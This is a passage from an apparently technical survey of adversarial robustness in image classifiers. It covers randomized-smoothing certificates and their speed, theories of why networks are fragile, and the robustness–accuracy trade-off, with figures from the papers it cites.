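Compared with σ = 1 alone, the fine-tuned version more than doubled accuracy at radius 0 and was slightly better at radius 2. At radius 1, however, σ = 0.5 alone certified 38.6%, while the fine-tuned version certified 27.5%. Confident errors, meaning those with a clear majority vote, explain part of this gap. On CIFAR-10, using several noise levels without fine-tuning cut errors with a split vote from 43.8% to 5.0% of images but raised confident errors from 7.6% to 14.5%.

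### Adding noise to only some pixels

An attacker who can change only a few pixels is easier to resist, but ordinary smoothing still adds noise to every pixel. Ablation instead hides randomly chosen pixels. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) combines the two methods by selecting each pixel with probability s and adding Gaussian noise only to the selected pixels. An extra input channel marks the noisy pixels for the classifier.

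Their threat model allows changes to at most r pixels, with a total ℓ2 length of at most ε. The noise can hide the attack only if it covers all the changed pixels. The chance that it misses at least one is

Δ = 1 − sʳ

In the worst case, the classifier is right about the original image every time this happens and wrong about the attacked one. The certificate removes these votes and applies the Gaussian argument to the rest. With p again the winner's probability, the prediction is safe if

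ε < σ · [ Φ⁻¹((p − Δ)/(1 − Δ)) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − Δ))) ]

With s = 0.85 and three changed pixels, Δ is 0.39. At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified length is 0.62, about half the 1.16 from ordinary smoothing. The method can still certify a greater length than ordinary smoothing because 15% of the pixels stay clean, which lets the classifier handle stronger noise and so allows a higher σ or p.

Scholten and colleagues tested hierarchical smoothing on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with r = 3 and ε = 0.35. Their plots show that ordinary smoothing had higher clean accuracy than ablation but certified fewer images. Hierarchical smoothing gave better trade-offs than either. Its advantage was largest when the attacker could make large changes to a few pixels, and it disappears if the attacker can change every pixel.

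The choice of s also limits how many changed pixels the method can certify against, however good the classifier is. A certificate against r changed pixels requires sʳ to be above one half, so with s = 0.85 the method can certify against at most four.

### Getting more from the same samples

*The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) reduces the sampling error instead of changing the noise. A vote records only which class scored highest. If a two-class network gives "cat" a score between 0.49 and 0.51 on every noisy copy, the scores hardly vary, but the votes can switch between 0 and 1 with a variance as high as 0.25, the maximum.

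Delattre and colleagues therefore average softer scores. The variance of a score under Gaussian noise is at most σ²L², where L is its Lipschitz constant, so a less sensitive network needs fewer copies for a precise estimate. To benefit from this, they use the empirical Bernstein bound, which allows for an error of

√(2S · ln(2/α) / n) + 7 · ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))

where S is the variance measured in the sample, n is the number of copies and α is the accepted chance of a wrong bound. With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, this allowance is 0.021 when S is 0.25 and 0.006 when S is 0.01.

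Softer scores are also closer together across classes, which shrinks the certified radius. For each image, the method tries three ways of converting logits to scores, each at 50 levels of softness, on a small sample of noisy copies. It picks the combination with the largest certified radius, then computes the actual certificate from new noisy copies so that the selection can't bias the result.

The method also bounds the runner-up's score separately, using an alternative formula from Cohen and colleagues:

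R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) ]

with q an upper bound on the runner-up. If the winner has 0.45 and the runner-up 0.10, the simpler formula gives no certificate, because 0.45 is below one half. This one gives a radius of 0.29 at σ = 0.5.

Delattre and colleagues applied the method to Carlini and colleagues' denoise-and-classify system without retraining it. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 58.25% to 60.22% at a radius of 0.5 and from 29.91% to 32.35% at a radius of 1. On ImageNet, it rose from 51.55% to 53.85% at a radius of 1 but stayed at 36.04% at a radius of 1.5. The method added at most about half a second of computation per image.

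Smoothing can give a stronger guarantee when the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Smoothing and a Lipschitz constraint each limit how fast the averaged scores can change, and Delattre and colleagues proved a joint limit that is up to 21% lower than either alone. On a CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz constant of 5, the joint limit certified 39.09% of images at a radius of 0.25, compared with 28.17% for smoothing alone and 27.18% for the Lipschitz limit alone.

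### Can the certificate be wrong?

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius, because the sample of noisy copies may be unrepresentative. Across 10,000 images, that would mean at most ten errors on average.

Reducing this risk only slightly lowers the largest radius that can be certified. With 100,000 noisy copies, lowering the accepted chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces that maximum from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to this setting. Deterministic certificates have no sampling error, but rounding and underestimated Lipschitz constants can make them wrong too.

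The theorem covers an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies, but a deployed system uses a finite number and abstains when the result is too close. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may push the vote near 50% and make the system abstain most of the time. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

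### Can smoothing be fast enough?

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the certified attack detector, argue that even an ordinary prediction needs hundreds to thousands of passes through the network, too many for real-time use.

However, predicting takes far fewer passes than certifying. Using 100 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet image and got 65% of images right. It abstained on 12%, compared with 4% using 1,000 copies and 1% using 10,000. An operator could certify a test set in advance, then run only the faster predictions after deployment. This doesn't help when each decision needs its own certificate, and 100 passes may still be too many for a car or a small device.

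Some methods speed up certification by using samples more efficiently, while keeping the statistical guarantee. Voráček (2024) improved the confidence bounds and used confidence sequences, which remain valid as samples arrive, so sampling can stop once the answer is clear. In timings by Lin and colleagues, this cut certification time on ImageNet from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds per image with almost the same certified accuracy. Another method trains a second network to predict the vote counts. It took 6.2 seconds per image but has no formal guarantee, and preparing its training data took at least 180 hours.

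Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, avoids repeated passes through the network:

1. Run the network once on the original image and compute how its internal features respond to small input changes.
2. Assume that this response is linear, so that Gaussian noise on the input becomes Gaussian noise on the logits.
3. Replace the resulting spread of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1.
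4. Draw 100,000 sets from it, count how often each class comes first, and put a lower confidence bound on the winner's share into σΦ⁻¹(p).

This took 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with a compact network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691 seconds.

The method makes much stronger assumptions than ordinary smoothing. A linear approximation is reliable for small changes, but noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 28 on a CIFAR-10 image. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on the error from the Dirichlet step when the logits vary little. This limit doesn't include the error from the linear approximation, and the method doesn't subtract either error from the radius. Its confidence bound accounts only for the random sampling in step 4.

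The paper's results suggest that these errors are large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, the method reports 75.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 1. At σ = 0.5, this radius requires the correct class to win at least 97.7% of the votes. But direct sampling on such a network confirmed a majority for only 8.4% of images. So for at least two thirds of the test images, the approximation gives the correct class nearly all the votes, although sampling real noisy copies did not confirm a majority. Lin and colleagues describe the guarantees as formal, but these figures should not count as certified accuracy for the smoothed network.

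### Why ℓ∞ guarantees are harder

Gaussian smoothing certifies robustness to ℓ2 perturbations, while most of the attacks in earlier sections were bounded in ℓ∞. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R also covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to R/√d, where d is the number of input values. For R = 1.16, this gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 5/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.8/255 on 224×224 ImageNet images.

This conversion works surprisingly well at small radii. After fine-tuning their classifier, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255. The best interval-based methods certified about 65% at 2/255, but without the extra data that helped train the fine-tuned classifier.

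Certifying a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Jeong and Shin's best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 16.2% at a radius of 1.5 and 8.8% at 2, whereas interval-based training certifies about 35% at 8/255. On ImageNet, 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image received the same label, σ would have to be at least 1.6, which is more than the range of a pixel value.

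Changing the shape of the noise doesn't seem to solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues in which Gaussian certificates converted to ℓ∞ gave the best ℓ∞ results. Blum and colleagues warned in 2020 that random smoothing might be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images.

Cohen and colleagues point out that higher resolution also helps, because larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise. For example, averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four. √d is also four times as large for the original image as for the averaged one, so if the classifier needs no fine detail, the two effects cancel and the ℓ∞ radius need not shrink.

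Another approach is to reduce the number of pixels that matter. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, use one noisy copy of the image to decide which regions to mask in the next. Masking helps because changes to hidden pixels no longer add to the attack's ℓ2 length. The theorem in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* shows that several noisy copies have the same certified radius as one copy with noise σ, where

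1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

even if each step depends on the results of the previous ones. Two copies with noise of 0.71 are therefore equivalent to one with 0.5. On ImageNet, the method raised certified accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by at most 1.6 points over ordinary smoothing.

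## Why does ordinary training produce fragile networks?

A network could be fragile because no accurate classifier for its data is robust, or because robust classifiers exist but ordinary training doesn't produce them. The first explanation can't fully account for fragility on CIFAR-10. Undefended networks lose nearly all their accuracy under attack at the usual radii, while the best adversarially trained network is still 73.71% accurate.

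The theorems about whether robust classifiers exist apply to any classifier, but the theorems about training cover only simplified networks, mostly with two layers. The evidence for full-sized image classifiers comes from experiments.

### When can a robust classifier exist?

Some theorems imply that adversarial examples are unavoidable. One shows that, for data spread over the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, a small perturbation can make any classifier err on nearly every input from one of two classes. Yet people recognise photographs despite small perturbations, so these theorems cannot apply to photographs.

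Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, argue that they escape because they occupy very little of the input space. With inputs scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, a class is concentrated if there is a set S that satisfies

probability of S ≥ 1 − δ, volume of S ≤ C · e^(−nε)

where n is the number of input values. Suppose a classifier has a robust error of at most δ against ℓ2 perturbations of length ε. The theorem states that at least one class must then be concentrated, with C equal to the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. If all K classes are equally common, every class is concentrated, with Kδ in place of δ and the largest such volume as C.

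The proof uses the fact that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region is close to its surface. If a classifier is robust on an image, the image must be at least ε from the surface of the region with its label. Every possible CIFAR-10 image fits in a ball of radius 27.7, on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. The points at least 0.5 from the ball's surface form a smaller ball of radius 27.2. Volume grows with the 3,072nd power of the radius, so the smaller ball has about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ of the original volume. By the Brunn–Minkowski theorem, no other shape with the same volume as the original ball has more of it at least 0.5 from the surface.

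Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably concentrated, which is plausible anyway because almost every random choice of pixel values looks like noise. But the theorem requires so little concentration that data could be spread evenly through the smaller ball in the example, which is 98% as wide as the original, and still qualify. A robust classifier can also be useless. If 95% of images show dogs and 5% show cats, always answering "dog" gives a robust error of only 5%.

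Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because all the classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be mostly separated. Each class k must have a set S_k that contains all but a share δ of its examples, and at most a share γ of its examples may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ then exists. It assigns label k to every point within ε of S_k, with some adjustments where these regions overlap.

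For example, suppose one class lies very close to the plane x₁ = 0 and the other very close to the plane x₂ = 0, with each class spread evenly from −1 to 1 along its plane. Inputs near where the planes cross are ambiguous, but at a radius of 0.01 they make up only about 2% of each class.

The theorem doesn't say how to find the classifier, and other results show that finding one can be computationally hard even when it exists.

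### Data near low-dimensional subspaces

Pal and colleagues could construct a robust classifier for one kind of concentrated data. They assume that each class lies near a low-dimensional linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space. To classify an input x, their method tries to rebuild it from a few training images:

minimise ‖c‖₁ + (λ/2)‖e‖², subject to x = Sc + e

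The columns of S are the training images, c contains their weights, and e is the part of x that they leave unexplained. The ℓ1 norm ‖c‖₁ favours solutions that use few images, and the constant λ sets the penalty on e. The method then takes a vote among the labels of the images used in the solution.

Pal and colleagues proved that the solution selects the same training images throughout a flat-sided region around x, so the label can't change there. This region can extend much further in some directions than in others, and can therefore include very large perturbations, whereas a randomised-smoothing certificate covers the same distance in every direction.

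They compared the two methods on MNIST, with every image scaled to length 1. Randomised smoothing certified fewer than 10% of images beyond a radius of about 0.06. They then searched the flat-sided regions for perturbations that fooled the smoothed classifier, and its accuracy under this attack fell below 10% at a radius of about 0.4. The subspace classifier still classified many of these images correctly.

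The comparison is biased towards the subspace classifier, because the search covered only perturbations that provably can't change its label. Smoothing can certify some perturbations that the subspace method can't. The subspace method also assumes that clean training images lie exactly on linear subspaces, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets may not have this structure.

### How training can miss a robust network

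*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one fits the same data. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

Their data come from k clusters in d dimensions:

- Each cluster has a centre μ_j of length √d and a label y_j of +1 or −1.
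- Each example is a randomly chosen centre plus Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of at most 1 in each coordinate.
- The centres are nearly perpendicular, and there are not too many of them. With noise of 1/√d and exactly perpendicular centres, k can grow almost in proportion to d. With noise of 1 and random centres, k can grow roughly as √d.

Perpendicular centres are √(2d) apart, so there is plenty of room for a robust boundary. A two-layer ReLU network can achieve one by using a separate hidden neuron for each cluster:

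N(x) = Σ y_j · ReLU(4⟨μ_j, x⟩/d − 2)

where ⟨μ_j, x⟩ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. An example near a centre activates only that cluster's neuron, which outputs about 2. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions and 25 perpendicular centres. An attacker who starts at a centre must then move the input by at least 50 to change the label.

A linear classifier can also separate these clusters, but it is less robust. It uses the weights

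w = (1/d) Σ y_j μ_j

and gives the correct output of +1 or −1 at each centre. However, it responds to all 25 cluster directions at once. The attacker can move the input by 4 along each of them, a total distance of √(25 × 4²) = 20, and bring the output to zero. In general the distance is √(d/k), so the classifier becomes more fragile as the number of clusters grows. As in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, many small changes add up.

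Frei and colleagues proved that trained two-layer ReLU networks share this weakness, however wide they are. If each label has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length order √(d/k) changes the network's label for nearly every test example, whereas the robust network's labels change only under perturbations of order √d. The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for one of the two labels, works for all these examples and for every network that this training can converge to. Real adversarial examples transfer between networks in a similar way.

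Their training procedure is gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, using the logistic or exponential loss. The proof doesn't follow the weights step by step. It relies on an earlier result that applies once the loss is low enough for the network to classify every training example correctly. From then on, the direction of the weight vector θ approaches a solution of the first-order optimality conditions for

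minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to y_i · N(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

These conditions make each neuron's weights a weighted sum of training examples. Frei and colleagues show that every cluster contributes a similar total amount. Neurons that push the output up therefore combine all the positive clusters instead of each specialising in one, and neurons that push it down do the same with the negative clusters. The network classifies new examples well because it has learned every cluster, but it is sensitive to a perturbation that moves against all the clusters together.

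A different classifier can avoid this result on the same data. When the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example also gets new examples right, and changing its answer takes a perturbation of order √d.

The setting is much simpler than image classification. It has so few clusters that a flat boundary can separate the two labels, though Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds with many more clusters. The theorem gives only orders of magnitude for large d, so it can't predict how fragile a CIFAR-10 network will be. It proves that gradient-based training can cause fragility, but not that this mechanism is the main cause in deep image classifiers.

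### Do perturbations contain real features?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute this fragility more to the data. They argue that training uses any feature that predicts the label, even if a small perturbation can reverse the feature's link to the label. They call such features non-robust. On this view, an adversarial perturbation works because it adds real evidence for another class, although people can't see it. This is compatible with the cluster model, where the direction Σ y_j μ_j predicts the label and is also the attack direction.

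Their main experiment tested whether a network could learn from perturbations alone:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a target class for each training image and perturb the image slightly so that the classifier predicts that class.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images, then test it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

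| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target for each image | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, one fixed target for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The results with fixed targets are more striking. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that relies on visible shapes will call real dogs cats. Such a network would score below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, but the trained network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something useful from the perturbations. With random targets, the perturbations could also add traces of robust features, but a follow-up analysis found that these could explain only a small amount of accuracy.

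Non-robust features would also explain why attacks transfer, since different networks would learn the same ones from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from these images.

They don't claim that all adversarial examples work this way. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled a network but didn't transfer, and a new network couldn't learn to classify from them.

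*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) offers a geometric explanation of the same experiment. Suppose all the images lie at height 0, and the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below each cat image. The attack moves a cat image down to −2ε, and the experimenter labels it "guacamole". If the new network places its boundary ε above this image, the boundary is at −ε, where the old one was, so unaltered cat images are on the correct side. This explanation doesn't need a distinction between robust and non-robust features, but it assumes that the new network's boundary is about as far from its training images as the first network's was.

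### A theory of learning from mislabelled images

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the experiment can work in a simplified network. It has one hidden layer with leaky ReLUs and fixed output weights, and it separates two classes. The training images x_n, with labels y_n of +1 or −1, must be nearly perpendicular to one another. After unlimited training by gradient flow, the network labels an input z by the sign of

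f(z) = Σ λ_n y_n ⟨x_n, z⟩

where every λ_n is positive. The boundary is flat, so the best ℓ2 attack moves along the direction Σ λ_n y_n x_n or against it. The perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. It can look like noise to a person because it blends so many images, but it still contains information about both classes.

The second network's score is the sum of two terms. The first comes from the visible images and their wrong labels. The second comes from the perturbations and equals the first network's score f(z) multiplied by a positive constant. If the labels are random, contributions to the first term mostly cancel. For a test image that is weakly related to all N training images, the first term is at most of order d/N, and the second is of order d/√N. With enough training images, the perturbations therefore determine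 the prediction, and the two networks agree. However, the wrong labels can dominate for inputs that closely resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

The theory also covers perturbations that change only a few pixels and perturbations added to random noise. Noise is a useful check because it rules out accidental clues, such as a horse in the background of a frog photograph labeled "horse". A network trained only on perturbed noise can learn to classify natural images.

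Real photographs don't satisfy the theorem's assumption that images are nearly perpendicular. For 1,000 images of the same length, the theorem requires the cosine similarity between any two to be at most about 0.0003, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. A later paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), allows any data distribution but still covers only wide two-layer networks.

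### Are non-robust features useful for other kinds of learning?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help with more than supervised classification. They tested three methods that learn from unlabelled images: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion.

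Li and colleagues used a second procedure from Ilyas and colleagues to build one dataset meant to contain only robust features and another meant to contain only non-robust ones. The procedure adjusts an unrelated starting image until a chosen network's internal representation of it is similar to that of the target image. They used an adversarially trained network for the robust dataset and an ordinary network for the non-robust one. They then trained each method on these images, added a linear classifier, and divided its accuracy by that of the same method trained on natural images.

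Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features gave a ratio of 0.645 with supervised learning but only 0.141 with diffusion, while robust features gave 0.880 and 0.861. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all the methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between different kinds of learning.

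This weakens the idea that any good learner would pick up the same non-robust features. It doesn't contradict the mislabelled-image experiment, because a shortcut can still predict labels on new images. The test may also be biased against non-robust features. Li and colleagues extracted them from a supervised classifier, and a method that reconstructs images may not learn faint patterns because they contribute little to its loss.

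Their results are stronger evidence against another claim by Ilyas and colleagues, that ordinary training on images with only robust features produces a robust network. In one test at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, a network trained this way had 12.37% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With methods that learn without labels, robust accuracy was as low as 0.23%. The choice of data augmentation can change such results considerably, but removing non-robust features from the data, at least by this procedure, doesn't seem to be enough to make a network robust.

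Privacy research provides newer evidence from full-sized networks. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a face-recognition network. Across several existing defences, networks with lower robust accuracy tended to have better protection, and the relationship was close to linear (R² = 0.95). They then reversed the steps of adversarial training to make a 152-layer ResNet rely more on non-robust features. The reconstruction rate fell from 84% to 6.5%, and the network was more accurate than with competing privacy defences.

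This supports the idea that a network can classify well using patterns that mean little to people. But Torp and colleagues judge a network's reliance on non-robust features by how easily attacks fool it, so the experiment doesn't identify what those features are.

### What adversarial training changes early on

The theory so far concerns ordinary training. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (2023), analyse the first stage of adversarial training with mean-field theory, which describes very wide networks with random weights. The behaviour of each neuron in such a network is random, but averages over many neurons are predictable. Their adversarial loss is the largest change in the output that an attacker can cause, which resembles the penalty in TRADES. For L layers and radius ε, it is at most

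ε · β · ω^(L/2)

where ω depends on the variance of the weights and β on the norms used. If the change in the output means the largest change in any one logit, β is 1 for an ℓ2 attack and √(2d/π) for an ℓ∞ attack, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, this ℓ∞ value is about 44. Even before training, then, a network can be very sensitive to ℓ∞ perturbations of high-dimensional inputs. Depth can make this much worse. Raising ω from 1 to 1.1 makes the bound about 11 times larger in a 50-layer network.

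Adversarial training lowers the bound by shrinking the weights, but this can make a deep network untrainable. In a network without residual blocks, the squared size of the gradient is multiplied by ω at each layer. If ω falls from 1 to 0.9, only 12% of the squared size remains after 20 layers and less than 0.003% after 100. Residual blocks keep ω at 1 or above, so gradients don't vanish in this way.

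Extra width also helps, because the weights shrink more slowly in wide networks. Under adversarial training on MNIST at ε = 0.3, a 20-layer network without residual blocks could fit its training data when it was 512 neurons wide, but not when it was 256. Ordinary training worked at every depth and width that Kumano and colleagues tried.

They also estimate how much capacity the network keeps, using a measure of how strongly its outputs depend on its weights. After t training steps, capacity is proportional to

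L − a · t · L²/N

where N is the width and a is a constant that depends on the attack. Extra layers increase the initial capacity but also make it fall faster. To keep L²/N the same, a network that is twice as deep needs to be four times as wide.

This analysis makes no assumptions about the data and allows many layers, unlike the two-layer theorems, but it assumes that the network is extremely wide and that its weights still behave like random ones. Kumano and colleagues found that most of its predictions held well at widths above about 1,000, but some diverged from the networks' actual behaviour as training continued. In their experiments, width still strongly affected robustness after full training.

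## Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained networks usually label fewer ordinary images correctly than networks trained without attacks. If this loss comes from current training methods, a better method could improve accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images, but no method can remove a loss that is inherent in the data.

### A case where the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a kind of data on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. There are two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, and two kinds of feature. For example:

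- One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise.
- Each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.03 times the label, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Each weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average is typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 moves the average to −0.03 times the label, and accuracy drops to 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so this attack can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

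No combination of the features avoids the conflict. After the attack, a +1 example whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like an unattacked −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that follows the strong feature labels the first correctly and the second incorrectly. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of the clean data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow it in at most a fifth of those examples. Under attack, the classifier is then right at most a fifth as often as the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. With 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

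This limit holds no matter how much data the classifier is trained on. In experiments on real images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy with few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it on the full datasets.

People recognise photographs both accurately and robustly, which is one objection to the claim that robustness must reduce accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. Giving up those features would then reduce accuracy. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (*Neural Uncertainty Principle*, 2026) also argue that the conflict is intrinsic, but their inequality limits statistics of the loss gradient, not standard and robust accuracy themselves.

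### Are real classes far enough apart?

The example works only if an attacker can make one class look like the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that this doesn't happen with common image datasets. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table shows the smallest distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers.

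| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Twice the attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.010 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the attack radius. On CIFAR-10, for example, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 steps in at least one pixel, and perturbing both images by 8 steps can bring them at most 16 steps closer.

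Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists if the classes are at least 2r apart, where r is the attack radius. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. An attacker can move an input at most r from its own class, so it stays at least r from every other class.

The measured distances are weaker evidence than they seem. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest of thousands of differences, so two unrelated images almost always differ a lot in at least one pixel. The data in Tsipras and colleagues' example would pass the same test. In a sample the size of CIFAR-10, even the closest pair from different classes would differ by about 4 in some weak feature, compared with 0.12 for twice the attack radius. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that the classes in that example overlap because the noise has no upper limit, but measuring distances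 in a finite sample can't reveal such an overlap. They also acknowledge that their measurements describe samples, not the full distributions.

The theorem doesn't show how to find the classifier either, since the nearest-class rule requires every possible image of each class. If only the training images are available, the rule becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. Such classifiers label only about 35% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023, *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*).

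### Learning to be robust can take much more data

A robust classifier might exist but take more training data to learn than an ordinary one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes whose data follow simple bell-shaped distributions.

Suppose each example has 10,000 input features. Each feature averages +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite in the other, with noise that has a standard deviation of 3. A linear classifier can use a single training example as its weights, with the signs reversed if that example's label is −1. Its score on a new example is then about 10,000 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so it is almost always right.

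But these weights are mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit all of them. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the attack shifts the score by half the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 12,600, which is enough to reverse its sign. Averaging nine training examples cuts the noise in the weights from 3 to 1 and the shift to about 5,800, which makes the classifier both accurate and robust.

In general, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to ε²√d, where ε is the radius and d is the number of inputs, so doubling the radius takes four times as much data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. In this case, a model can be robust without losing accuracy if it has enough training data.

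How much extra training data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. If every input value is either +1 or −1, a classifier can remove small perturbations by rounding each value, and it needs no more training data than an ordinary classifier. This may be one reason robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

The data requirement can also be far larger. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, give an example in which it grows exponentially with the number of input features. All but one of the features are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each pattern. The last feature is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. An ordinary classifier can classify perfectly using the last feature alone. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule, and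 it can do no better than chance on patterns missing from its training data.

With 23 inputs there are about 4.2 million patterns. A training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them, so the average robust accuracy over all possible rules is at most 50.6%, barely better than guessing. This is true even though the classes are well separated and a perfectly robust classifier exists, so separation alone does not make robustness learnable from a realistic amount of data.

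### Does this happen with real images?

Real labels don't follow arbitrary rules, so the exponential example describes a worst case. To see whether CIFAR-10 has anything in common with it, Prach and Lampert used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which images vary most. They removed the 512 strongest of the 3,072 directions, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on what remained still reached about 85% test accuracy.

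The strongest directions were less useful. The first 16 contain about 72% of the variance. Using only these, an ordinary network could fit at least 99% of the training images, but its test accuracy was about 43%. When Prach and Lampert combined these 16 directions with the weak ones and left out those in between, ordinary training reached 86% accuracy, but robust training reached only 35% certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 therefore contains faint patterns that help an ordinary classifier much more than a robust one.

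They also trained Lipschitz-constrained networks on subsets of the CIFAR-10 training set, keeping total compute the same. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Extra compute helped much less. The architecture did not seem to be the main obstacle, because the same architecture could reach either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the training loss.

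Adversarial training has a similar problem with new images. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. For an ordinary network, the figures were 100% and 93.81%. Most of the accuracy lost to adversarial training therefore appeared only on new images.

Reducing this gap can improve both accuracies. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69% and its robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 48.58% to 52.32%. But with plain adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowered robust accuracy. Larger datasets have had a clearer effect, as in the web-scale ImageNet experiments, where both accuracies rose. This suggests that lack of data causes part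 of the loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that enough data would remove the loss.

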